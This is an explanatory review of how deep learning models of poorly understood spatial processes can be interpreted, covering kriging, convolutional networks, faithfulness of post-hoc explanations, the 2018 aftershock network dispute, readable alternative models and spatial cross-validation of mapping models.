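# Interpreting deep learning models of spatial processes that are poorly understood

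## Why learned spatial patterns are hard to interpret

Spatial inference uses measurements at some places to estimate values at other places, or to estimate what drives those values. For example, soil scientists map the soil of a whole region from scattered pits, and ecologists use a few thousand records of a plant to estimate where else it grows. A model makes these estimates from input variables called predictors, which are usually maps that already cover the whole area, such as elevation, rainfall or satellite images. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly used deep neural networks as the model. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, and fitting the network to data determines the numbers that govern those calculations.

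A deep network can learn a spatial pattern from examples, without a theory of it. This makes deep networks attractive when the mechanism, the real-world causal process that produces the pattern, is poorly understood, as with where aftershocks occur after a large earthquake. But it is hard to judge what the network has learned when there is no theory to compare it with. *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis* (Li, 2025) gives a central question of the field as "Why are things where they are?", which an accurate map does not answer.

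Most spatial inference depends on spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Two soil samples taken ten metres apart usually resemble each other more than two from opposite ends of a country, so a measurement carries some information about its surroundings. But measurements from the same small area also partly repeat one another, so a thousand clustered samples provide less information than a thousand scattered ones. Autocorrelation also means that two quantities that vary smoothly across a region can easily rise and fall together even if they are unrelated.

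### Kriging and its stated assumptions

The classical method is kriging. As Tinoco, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Spatial Learning*, set it out, kriging estimates the value at an unmeasured place s₀ as a weighted sum of the measured values:

Ẑ(s₀) = λ₁Z(s₁) + λ₂Z(s₂) + … + λₙZ(sₙ)

The weights λ come from a covariance function, a formula for how strongly the values at two places vary together. Analysts usually estimate it through the variogram, γ(h) = ½E[(Z(s) − Z(s + h))²], which is half the average squared difference between values separated by h. They compute this from the data, fit a standard curve to it, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights that give an unbiased estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Measurements close to the point being estimated typically get large weights, but two measurements side by side share a weight because each adds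 little to the other.

Anyone who doubts a kriged map can examine the assumptions and choices behind it. Kriging usually assumes stationarity and isotropy. *Statistical Deep Learning for Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Data* (Wikle and Zammit-Mangion, 2022) defines a covariance function as stationary if it depends only on the displacement between two places, and isotropic if it depends only on the distance between them. A geologist can object that a mountain range crosses the area, so similarity should fade faster across the range than along it. Fitting the curve also involves subjective choices, such as how to group distances and which family of curves to use, but these can be inspected too.

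Someone can understand a model's assumptions without knowing the mechanism behind the data. Wikle and Zammit-Mangion call the approach that includes kriging "descriptive" because it does not explicitly account for the process that generated the data. For example, a kriged map of air pollution does not represent chemistry or wind, so a reader could understand every number in it and still not know why the pollution is where it is.

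### How a convolutional network learns its features

Before deep learning, an analyst who wanted a model to account for surroundings or history had to design a variable to represent them. *Deep learning and process understanding for data-driven Earth system science* (Reichstein, Camps-Valls and colleagues, 2019) gives examples such as rainfall summed over past months as a sign of drought, or a measure of texture in a satellite image. It also gives examples that show the limits of this approach. Forecasters recognise a hurricane by its eye and the symmetric outflow around it, which no single pixel can show. The spread of fire depends on how dry each patch of fuel is and on how the patches connect across the land. An analyst could design a measure of connected fuel, but would first have to guess that connection matters, and at what scale.

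A convolutional neural network builds such variables during fitting. Its input is a stack of grids, one for each predictor, much as a colour photograph is a stack of red, green and blue grids. Its basic component is a filter, a small array of weights. *Spatial Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Parker and Lund, 2024) describes a network in which each filter is two cells by two. A convolutional layer places the filter over a block of the grid, multiplies each cell by the corresponding weight, and writes the sum of the four products into a new grid. It then moves the filter along one cell and repeats the calculation.

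Suppose a filter has +1 in both cells of its left column and −1 in both cells of its right column. If the elevation is 300 metres on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 200. Over flat ground it is zero. The new grid therefore maps where the land falls away to the east. The network then applies an activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zeros and lets the network represent nonlinear relationships. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grids, so each of its cells depends on a wider block of the original landscape. After enough layers, a single number can summarise a pattern many kilometres across.

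The network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them without anyone choosing their values. The network makes predictions for places where measurements exist, and a loss function, often the sum of squared differences between prediction and measurement, scores them. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves all the weights a small step that way. This cycle repeats many times.

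In *Convolutional neural networks improve species distribution modelling by capturing the spatial structure*, Deneu, Servajean and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 97,683 records of 4,520 plant species in France. For each record they cut out a patch of 64 by 64 cells from 77 map layers covering climate, soil, elevation, land cover and nearness to water. The network reduced these 315,392 numbers to 2,048 learned features, and a linear model turned the features into a probability for each species. To test whether the surroundings mattered, the team trained the same architecture on patches in which every cell held the value at the plant's own location. This version predicted less accurately, and the gain from including the landscape structure was noticeable for rare species. However, the team split the records into training and test sets at random, so many test plants may have grown close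 to training plants, and the comparison doesn't show how well the advantage would hold in a region with no records.

Those 2,048 features are hard to interpret, even though the last layer, which uses them, is an ordinary linear model. It has one coefficient per feature per species, more than nine million altogether, and each coefficient gives the amount by which one feature raises or lowers the score of one species. But the features have no names, and each is the product of all the layers beneath it. In this case, those layers combine maps with different scales. A span of 64 cells covers 64 kilometres on the climate maps and under two kilometres on the map of nearness to water, so a filter that covers both adds together values from different places on the ground.

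Individual weights are no more informative. Doubling every weight (and the constant term) that leads into a rectified linear unit, and halving every weight that leads out of it, leaves all predictions unchanged. So does exchanging two units in a layer along with their connections. A weight of 0.7 is therefore not evidence of anything by itself. Networks also have a great many weights. With an input grid of only ten by ten cells, the 128 filters in Wang and colleagues' design would contain 512 weights, and the first fully connected layer after them would contain over a million.

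Tinoco and colleagues point out that convolutional networks assume local patterns repeat across the area, because the same filter passes over the whole grid. This assumption loosely resembles stationarity. Their network, fitted to a single partly measured field, was about as accurate as kriging, and with careful tuning it was more accurate where the field varied irregularly. But fitting the network does not produce a covariance function that a geologist could examine.

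### The hope that prediction would bring understanding

When geoscientists had only recently taken up deep learning, Reichstein and colleagues expected it to matter more in their field than in computer vision. Engineers working on photographs could design good features by hand because people already know a lot about surfaces, edges and light. Earth scientists often lack such knowledge, and "the less processes are understood, the fewer high-quality hand-crafted features" they can expect to have. Learned features would therefore help most where understanding was weakest, and might reveal connections nobody had thought of.

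In one example of understanding gained from data, global estimates from machine learning indicated that climate models were overestimating photosynthesis in tropical rainforest. The mismatch led scientists to new hypotheses about how light passes through a forest canopy, and the revised models did better in other regions and agreed better with measurements on leaves. The understanding came from comparing the estimates with an existing physical model and asking why they disagreed, which did not require knowing how the learned model worked inside. This approach cannot be used where there is no physical model.

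The paper put interpretability first among five challenges and described the field as far from having self-explanatory models. It warned that a model can do well on test data and still go badly wrong outside the conditions it was fitted to. It also noted, fairly, that modern Earth system models are hard to trace back to their assumptions too. Despite these obstacles, *How Interpretable Machine Learning Can Benefit Process Understanding in the Geosciences* (Jiang, Sweet and colleagues, including Reichstein, 2024) presents methods for revealing the reasoning behind predictions as a new opportunity to understand the Earth system.

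### Three questions that need different evidence

Much of the difficulty in interpreting learned spatial patterns comes from treating three questions as one: whether the map predicts well where nothing was measured, which inputs the network uses, and whether those inputs drive the actual process.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a medical case from earlier research that separates three questions: which inputs a model uses, how well it predicts elsewhere, and whether those inputs are related to what it predicts. Networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays did well on held-out images. Explanations of their predictions highlighted, among other things, the small markers that show which side of the body is which. To test whether the networks used the markers, the researchers swapped them between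 positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which showed that the networks did use them. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The researchers could tell that the markers had nothing to do with the disease because they knew that the positive and negative images had come from different sources and knew what radiologists look at; neither test could have established this.

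Accuracy at new sites gave a warning in that example, but it doesn't always. For example, a plant may require cool summers in a region where summer temperature falls steadily with elevation. One network might predict the plant's range from temperature and another from elevation. If the two predictors are closely correlated across all the sites anyone can survey, both networks produce the same map and the same test scores, and adding more sites of the same kind won't distinguish them. (Modellers call the set of models that predict about equally well but use the inputs differently a Rashomon set.) The predictions differ only when the relationship between temperature and elevation changes. If the climate warms, the network that uses temperature predicts that the plant's range will move uphill, while the one that uses elevation predicts no change.

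Such differences matter when someone wants to act on a map. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review, gives the example of vegetation and the loss of buildings to wildfire. A model that links the two may work well for finding neighbourhoods at risk, but that does not mean that clearing the vegetation, and changing nothing else, would save the predicted number of buildings.

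### Explaining a model and describing the world

A model is interpretable to the degree that people can understand it and its components directly. Kriging and small decision trees are interpretable in this sense. For deep networks, researchers mostly rely on post-hoc explanation, in which they leave the trained network unchanged and use a second method to produce a simplified account of it, such as a ranking of predictors or a map of the cells that influenced a prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interpretability from post-hoc explanation in this way, but notes that usage varies.

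The meanings of "interpretability" and "explainability" vary considerably between papers. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure, by whatever means, and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. This distinction applies directly to maps. People can look at the filters a convolutional network has learned, but what they learn is often visual and qualitative, and difficult to connect to anything physically meaningful.

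An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the network computes. This is hard to check because, although every weight is available, there is no reference summary of a million weights to compare the explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, reports that researchers instead assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. Plausibility is one of the weaker proxies. The climate-resilience review, which found explanation methods in 27 of its studies (19.7%), cautions that a plausible picture of the influential inputs does not show that the model learned what the picture suggests.

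Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes how the network works, which may differ from how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin consider a network that predicts the phenomenon correctly for every possible input, and an explanation that reports its workings without error. A second network could give the same outputs by a different internal route, and an equally faithful explanation would report that route instead. At most one of the routes matches how the world works. Accuracy measures only whether the outputs are correct, and faithfulness only whether the explanation matches the network, so even perfect accuracy and faithfulness can't show which route, if either, is right.

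Oh and Jin accept that a record of correct predictions is reason enough to believe a model's predictions, but not to believe claims about mechanism. They seem to be right about mechanism. The plant ecologist with the elevation map had good reason to trust it within the region surveyed, but not to conclude that altitude limits the plant. A faithful explanation of an accurate network can still suggest a hypothesis, provided that theory, experiment or evidence from a better-known system gives some independent reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

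### What a missing mechanism takes away

Higgs and colleagues show how much easier the job is with equations in hand. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a drastically simplified model of convection that meteorologists treat as the standard example of chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state here is three numbers rather than a map, but every influence of one number on another is known. For example, raising y by one unit raises the rate of change of x by ten, and z has no direct effect on x. The team trained a small network to forecast the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data, where 1 is a perfect score. They then used the equations to calculate how each output should respond to a small change in each input, and compared the results with explanations of the network.

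The explanations agreed least with the physics in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecast best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors do not grow in a stable region, so a network can have the wrong responses to its inputs and still forecast accurately. In the unstable region, where forecasts were worse, the network had captured the dominant direction in which disturbances grow. Someone relying on forecast accuracy would therefore have trusted the dynamics the network had learned in the wrong places, and could not have discovered the mistake without the equations.

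Meteorologists can do a rougher version of the same check because they have physical models that calculate how a forecast responds to changes in its starting conditions. Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons. In the first, the growth of the storm Xynthia depended mainly on the same narrow band of moisture in both an AI model and a physical model. In the other comparison, the AI model GraphCast overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten.

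No comparable set of equations exists for a plant's range or the pattern of aftershocks, so most studies rely on an expert to judge whether an explanation makes sense. Higgs and colleagues call such assessments subjective, because an explanation can match a scientist's prior understanding and still misrepresent the network. There is fairly direct evidence that people are prone to this error, though it comes from text and photographs rather than maps. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) acknowledges that, while preparing the experiment, the researchers had rated machine-made explanations highly when these highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw a prediction with an explanation tended to believe the prediction whether or not it was correct, although they were somewhat more confident in the correct ones. *Towards a Collective Agenda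 on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* (2021) warns remote-sensing researchers about the same tendency.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers that human experts suffer from confirmation bias too, and that nobody proposes to stop listening to them. That is a fair point, but an expert's opinion is a useful check on a network only if it is somewhat independent of the network, and often it is not. The person who approves the explanation may well have chosen the predictors, and may have tried several explanation methods before settling on one whose output looked reasonable. If the process is poorly understood, the expert's expectation might also be wrong, and an explanation that agrees with it would then give false reassurance.

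Surprising explanations are no easier to interpret. Suppose a network that maps a rare tree depends heavily on distance to the nearest road. Vehicles may carry the seeds, or botanists may record trees near where they park. A faithful explanation would look the same in both cases, so running a second explanation method would not help. Searching plots chosen without regard to roads would at least show whether the pattern comes from where botanists record trees.

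## Deciding whether an opaque network is needed

All of these difficulties come from choosing a model that people cannot read, so it makes sense to check first whether that choice was necessary. Researchers can do this by training and testing a simple comparison model on the same data and measuring how much accuracy the network adds. If it adds nothing, the simple model can replace it and nobody needs to explain the network. The simple model leaves only a little unexplained if the network adds a little accuracy. A dispute among seismologists about aftershocks shows how much this comparison can change the interpretation of a result.

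### The aftershock network

When a fault slips in a large earthquake, or mainshock, it changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and aftershocks follow. Seismologists have reliable empirical laws for how quickly they die away, but the locations of aftershocks are harder to forecast. The criterion seismologists use most is the Coulomb failure stress change, which combines the change in shear stress along a fault with the change in the pressure that clamps it shut. To calculate it, they must assume the orientation of the faults that might slip.

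In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) tried to learn the pattern without that assumption. They took 199 published models of how faults had slipped in 118 mainshocks, and divided the rock around each rupture into cubes five kilometres wide, out to 100 kilometres away and 50 kilometres down. For each cube, they calculated how the mainshock had changed the stress and checked an earthquake catalogue for aftershocks in the following year. The network received the absolute values of the stress change's six independent components and the negatives of those values, for twelve inputs in all. It had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 adjustable parameters, and its output was a score between 0 and 1 for whether a cube would contain an aftershock. The team trained it on about three-quarters of the mainshocks and tested it on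 the rest.

The team measured the network's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of aftershock cubes that the model caught against the share of empty cubes that it wrongly flagged, for every threshold above which a cube's score could count as predicting aftershocks. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen cube without any, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The network's AUC was 0.849. The AUC for Coulomb stress was 0.583, even though the team used whichever of four sign conventions worked best for Coulomb stress in each earthquake.

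To find out what the network had learned, DeVries and colleagues then ran it on an idealised fault and compared the resulting map with 40 simpler quantities. Three each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the map: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (a measure of how strongly stress distorts a material), and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. They concluded that deep learning had improved the forecasts and identified physical quantities that may control how earthquakes are triggered.

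### The same accuracy from two parameters

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the test with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve to give a number between 0 and 1, as a single unit in a network can. With the sum of absolute stress components as its only input, this two-parameter model matched the network. The AUC rose slightly when they replaced stress with two more basic quantities, the distance from the rupture and the average slip on the fault. In a later 2019 review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, they added that much smaller networks did equally well on the original twelve inputs.

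| Model | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 1 stress quantity | none | 0.58 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 30 units | 12 stress values | 421 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | sum of absolute stress components | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model in the table is short enough to write out:

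P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)))

Here r is the distance from the cube to the rupture and d is the average slip, both in metres. If the fault slipped by one metre, log₁₀ d is zero. At ten kilometres, log₁₀ r is 4, the inner bracket is 0.90, and P is about 0.71. At thirty kilometres, the bracket is −0.21 and P is about 0.45. Tripling the distance has cut the odds, P/(1 − P), from 2.46 to 0.81, or to about a third. The odds are almost exactly inversely proportional to distance because the coefficient 2.32 is very close to the natural logarithm of 10. The coefficient for slip is half as large, so quadrupling the slip doubles the odds. Anyone can work this out from the formula with a calculator, but no comparable exercise is possible with the network's 13,451 weights.

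But P is not the frequency with which aftershocks occur. Only 85,850 of the 4,743,090 cubes in the original training data contained any, which is 1.8%. Both teams discarded most of the empty cubes during training so that the model saw the two kinds in balance, and its scores therefore describe a world where half of all cubes have aftershocks. Multiplying the odds by the true ratio of aftershock cubes to empty ones gives a rough correction, and brings 0.71 down to about 4% and 0.45 down to about 1.5%. The test results agree with this. Of the cubes that the formula scored above 0.5, only 5.4% contained an aftershock. (Statisticians call this percentage the precision.)

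A model can have a high AUC and a low precision because the AUC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are. Suppose 180 out of 10,000 cubes contain aftershocks, and a model flags 80% of them along with a quarter of the empty cubes. That is a respectable ranking, but only 144 of the 2,599 flagged cubes contain aftershocks. The deep network's precision was about as low as the formula's, so neither AUC would have helped much in deciding where to send inspectors.

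### What was left of the explanation

The three stress quantities closely matched the network. DeVries and colleagues' own figures give two of them, maximum shear stress and the von Mises criterion, an AUC of 0.847 each when used alone, against 0.849 for the network. When the team left out the deepest cubes, these two did slightly better than the network, but the network did better in 18 of 20 further runs on other selections of the data. According to Mignan and Broccardo, members of the same team had already published scores of about 0.85 for such quantities in 2017, before the match with the network made them look like a discovery.

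*Nature*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Brendan Meade, one of the original authors. In the reply, quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade dismissed the finding that a simpler model could closely approximate the network as nothing new, calling it "a core result of our paper". The paper does report this, but it also credits deep learning with the improvement over Coulomb stress, and the approximation undermines that claim. If shear stress alone predicts aftershocks as well as the network does, the improvement came from replacing Coulomb stress with a better quantity, and a network wasn't needed to use it.

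The data scientist Rajiv Shah (2019) made a separate criticism in *Stand Up for Best Practices*, accusing the paper of misusing deep learning. According to Synced, Shah noticed that the network scored higher on the test data than on the training data and suspected that information had leaked between them. DeVries and Meade answered that the concern had no scientific foundation and that their goal was insight into aftershocks, and *Nature* declined to issue a correction. Whoever was right, leakage would be more likely to inflate the score of a model with 13,451 parameters than that of a model with two, so the dispute gives no reason to think the network was the better model.

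It is also unclear whether the network learned anything about stress. The team calculated the stress in those cubes, which nobody had measured, from models of fault slip that other researchers had inferred from recordings. The calculation assumed that the crust is uniform and elastic. Mignan and Broccardo explain in their review that stress calculated this way depends largely on a cube's distance from the rupture and how far the fault slipped. The sign of the stress carries directional information, such as which areas the earthquake loaded and which it relieved. Taking absolute values removed the sign and left little more than information about distance and slip.

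Distance was among the 40 quantities that DeVries and colleagues compared with the network's idealised map. It accounted for less of that map than the three stress quantities did, but distance and slip together predicted real aftershocks at least as well. The quantity that best describes a network therefore may not be the one that best describes the world, even when the network predicts well. The readable formula doesn't establish the physical cause either, because stress and distance give nearly the same scores, much as temperature and elevation did in the earlier plant example.

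### Choosing a comparison model that could win

The original paper compared its network with a weak model, Coulomb stress, which scored 0.58 against the network's 0.85. In *Forecasting aftershocks*, Mignan (2019) suggests that Coulomb stress might also have reached about 0.85 if the team had assumed that the mainshock released all of the regional stress, which would have raised the predicted risk all around the rupture. Mignan calls this speculation, and nobody had tested it at the time, but this single assumption could account for most of the gap between the two models.

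Weak comparisons were common in papers that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 of these papers. Virtually all claimed success, but only 47% compared the network with anything else. Some compared it with a Poisson model, which assumes that earthquakes occur independently of one another, although real earthquakes cluster strongly. One paper reported that its network beat a Poisson model but performed very similarly to a Weibull model, which is almost as simple and lets the chance of an earthquake change with the time since the last one.

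Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, found the same problem in an earlier version of the same study. The network forecast weekly earthquake counts in large grid cells over the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. It used recent seismic activity and a learned embedding for each cell, a short list of numbers that lets the network treat each cell differently. The linear model it had beaten had no equivalent of this embedding. When Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell, the network's advantage fell to 3.4% of the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits counts. That difference was well within chance (p = 0.57), and all of it came from one week in one cell out of 4,420 scored. Without that week, the network was 0.7% worse.

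Most of the original advantage therefore came from knowing that some cells have more earthquakes than others. Someone trying to explain the network might have spent months studying how it combined seismic energy with the time since the last large earthquake. This problem is probably common in spatial inference, since most quantities have a typical level that varies from place to place, and a flexible model can learn that level from almost any input that identifies the place. A fair comparison model needs the same information as the network, including location, and equally careful tuning. The network also needs several training runs from different random starting weights. Alim's first version relied on a single run, and five of the six effects in its main table changed sign when re-examined.

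### Aftershock forecasting since the dispute

The comparison model that seismologists now take most seriously is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger others. As *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) writes it, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k(mⱼ) g(t − tⱼ)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. The function k gives more aftershocks to larger magnitudes, and g makes them die away with time. A spatial version multiplies each term by a third function, which falls with distance from the earlier earthquake. People can inspect each part separately, which is one reason why the 2026 paper uses ETAS as its reference.

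Several teams have since replaced these fixed functions with learned ones. Mizrahi and Jozinović (2024), in *Modeling the Asymptotic Behavior of Higher-Order Aftershocks with Deep Learning*, describe three machine-learning forecasters from 2023 as performing about as well as ETAS or slightly better. But Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, says that neural models that keep ETAS's event-by-event structure have not yet beaten a well-calibrated ETAS on a shared benchmark.

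Zhu's own model, QuakeGen, works with whole maps. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by maps of recent earthquakes, until a possible map of the coming aftershocks remains. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible outcomes. On sequences from around the world, QuakeGen outperformed the forecast that the US Geological Survey uses in practice. That forecast is easier to beat than ETAS, because the Survey's model uses generic settings for each type of region and describes only the aftershocks of a single mainshock. On daily forecasts for southern California, QuakeGen matched ETAS.

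The network may still be needed here despite the tie in accuracy, because Zhu points to a real weakness in ETAS. Its standard spatial function depends only on distance, so in the first hours after a mainshock it forecasts a nearly circular halo, whereas real aftershocks line up along faults. ETAS reproduces the line only after enough aftershocks have occurred to trace it, while QuakeGen produces elongated patterns that a circular function can't express. The distance-and-slip formula has a similar limitation, since it gives the same score to every cube at a given distance from the rupture. It matched the 2018 network partly because that network had no directional information and processed each cube separately, so the match does not show that aftershocks have no directional pattern.

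### Readable models and how they work

Several kinds of model fall between a three-parameter formula and a deep network. They can learn relationships whose shape nobody specified in advance and still produce something people can read.

An additive neural network gives each predictor its own small network and adds up the results. For landslides, the score of a hillside might be b + f₁(slope) + f₂(rainfall) + f₃(distance to a river), where b is a constant and each f is a network with a single input. Training fits all of them together. The modeller then plots each f as a curve, and together the curves show the complete model exactly. The distance-and-slip formula has the same structure, but Mignan and Broccardo chose logarithms for its two curves, whereas an additive network would have learned their shapes.

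An additive model with one curve per predictor cannot represent interactions between predictors. Heavy rain adds as much to the score of a flat field as to that of a steep slope. The modeller can add a term f(slope, rainfall) and plot it as a surface, but combinations of three or more predictors soon become hard to draw. Each curve also takes only one number per place, so someone would have to design variables to describe the surroundings, whereas a convolutional network learns them from the data.

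A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average value of the training cases with the same answers. Each question in an ordinary tree involves only one variable, such as whether longitude is below 20.5, so the boundaries on a map can only run north–south or east–west. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SX-GeoTree*, describe geographic trees that can also split places by which side of a slanting line they lie on, or by whether they lie inside an ellipse. Their own version selects each question by multiplying three criteria together: how much the question reduces the squared error, how little spatial autocorrelation remains in the errors, and whether places where the predictors seem to work in similar ways also get similar explanations.

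This tree stayed within 0.01 R² of ordinary decision trees on economic output in 83 counties of Fujian and 21,613 house prices in Seattle, and its score for consistent explanations roughly doubled. The extra requirements therefore reduced accuracy very little compared with other trees, but the comparison does not measure what a modeller would lose by giving up a deep network. Consistent explanations can also be wrong. If house prices follow different rules on either side of a school-district boundary, a criterion that rewards similar explanations for similar places might favour the wrong tree. A tree with hundreds of questions is also too long to read in practice.

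Equation discovery searches for a formula, often by starting with a list of candidate terms and using regression to find a few that reproduce the data. For the Lorenz system described earlier, the list might contain a constant, x, y, z, and all their squares and products, which is ten terms for each of the three equations. The method estimates 30 coefficients and penalises every one that isn't zero. With clean, frequent measurements, it should keep only the seven terms in the true equations. The result is attractive because it looks like physics, but it depends on having the right terms in the list and the right variables in the data, and neither is certain when the process is poorly understood. If the true cause was never measured, the search will still return a formula, built from whichever measured variables vary with that cause.

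The last option is to keep a statistical model and put a network inside one part of it. Wikle and Zammit-Mangion review such hybrids. Many describe how a quantity moves through space over time:

Yₜ₊₁(s) = ∫ k(s, r) Yₜ(r) dr + ηₜ(s)

The next value at place s is a weighted sum of the current values at all places r, plus a random disturbance η. The weights k can be interpreted directly. If k is largest for places west of s, the mapped quantity is moving east. In earlier work on sea-surface temperature and rainfall, Wikle and Zammit-Mangion used a network to estimate how such dynamics change over space and time. A meteorologist can compare the estimated movement with the winds, even without knowing how the network produced the estimate. These models also quantify the uncertainty of their predictions, which standard networks usually do not. They need not be less accurate, as Wikle and Zammit-Mangion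 cite hybrids that predicted land temperature and air pollution better than more classical spatial methods.

Mizrahi and Jozinović built a different kind of hybrid, a network with 4,296 parameters that predicts the average result of ETAS simulations from the model's settings. ETAS needs thousands of simulations to forecast the aftershocks of aftershocks, and 20,000 of them took 54 minutes on average in their tests. The network takes less than a thousandth of a second. Its forecast still relies on ETAS as the theory of aftershocks. The network is opaque, but this matters much less than usual because anyone who doubts it can run the simulations and compare.

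### Rudin's argument and where it stops

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, so for important decisions it's better to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least where the predictors are already meaningful. When the Rashomon set (the models that predict about equally well) is large, there is a good chance that it contains a readable model, so it is worth looking for one.

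The aftershock dispute fits this argument closely, because the network had twelve tabulated inputs with known definitions and a readable model of equal accuracy existed. Alim's study also supports the argument. ETAS greatly underestimated the chance of an unusually busy week. Its expected number of such cell-weeks was 0.72 in a test period that had six. Adding one parameter for how widely the counts vary raised the expected number to 4.45, which is statistically compatible with six. Without such a comparison, researchers could easily have treated the failure of ETAS as a reason to use a network.

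However, spatial inference often fails to meet Rudin's condition that the predictors be meaningful, as when they are the pixels of a satellite image. Mignan, who argued firmly against the aftershock network, still recommends deep learning for images and seismic recordings. Zhu reports that networks now detect earthquakes in recordings about as reliably as human analysts.

Simple models can also be much less accurate even when the inputs are few and well defined. Mizrahi and Jozinović replaced their network with a linear regression, hoping for a readable formula, but its squared error was about ten times the network's. A linear model also did much worse than a network on a synthetic benchmark of sea temperatures, discussed later with attribution methods. Readable models are not always safer on new data either. When Alim tested all the models on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026, one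 linear model's forecasts rose far too high outside the range it had been fitted to.

A readable model can also mislead people about an unknown process because it is so easy to believe. An additive model rules out interactions before it is fitted to any data, and a circular function rules out alignment along faults. Readers may then mistake the absence of these effects for a finding, when the modeller assumed it. With a readable model they can at least see the assumption and test it, for instance by mapping the errors to see whether they line up along known faults. This is a strong reason to fit the readable model first, but not a reason to fit only that model.

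If a network beats a fair comparison model by more than chance would explain, on a test suited to the map's purpose (test choice is discussed in the next section), it has probably found something the simpler model cannot represent. The cases where the two models disagree and the network is right are the most informative. For QuakeGen and ETAS, these would be the early forecasts where QuakeGen's pattern follows a fault and ETAS's is circular. Explaining the whole network would mostly reveal what seismologists already know, that aftershocks are more likely near the rupture.

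## Testing a map away from its training data

Whether a network beats a simpler model can depend on where the test points lie. A map gives predictions for every place in an area, but most of those places have never been measured. Map accuracy is how close the predictions are to the truth over the whole area, not only at the sampled points. Researchers usually estimate it by cross-validation. They divide the measurements into groups called folds, then score the predictions for each fold after training a model on the others. The score depends heavily on how they divide the measurements.

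### Why a random split flatters clustered data

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) showed how large the effect can be. The researchers used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate forest biomass, the weight of living trees above ground, for squares one kilometre wide. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from 27 maps of climate, terrain and soil and nine satellite maps of reflected light.

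With ten random folds, the model's R² (here the squared correlation between prediction and measurement) was 0.53, and its typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When the team instead grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held back a whole cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average biomass everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes.

The inventories came from logging concessions, so the squares form dense clusters with wide gaps between them. Biomass in this region is correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres. A random split leaves almost every test square surrounded by training squares. If 50 sites have ten plots each and the 500 plots are divided randomly into ten folds, on average eight of a test plot's nine neighbours at its site are in the training data. A flexible model can score well by reproducing those neighbours'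 values, but most places on the map have no training plots so close.

The model can do this even without coordinates, because the combination of climate, terrain and reflectance roughly identifies a location. When Ploton and colleagues trained a second model to predict a square's location from the same predictors, its typical error was about 25 kilometres.

In a third test, the team held back one square at a time and also removed all training squares within a set distance of it. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 kilometres, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. The team used only test squares whose predictor values were within the range of the remaining training data, so values outside that range do not explain the fall. Modellers often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but this would also have missed the problem, because the errors had no such patterns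 after the random split.

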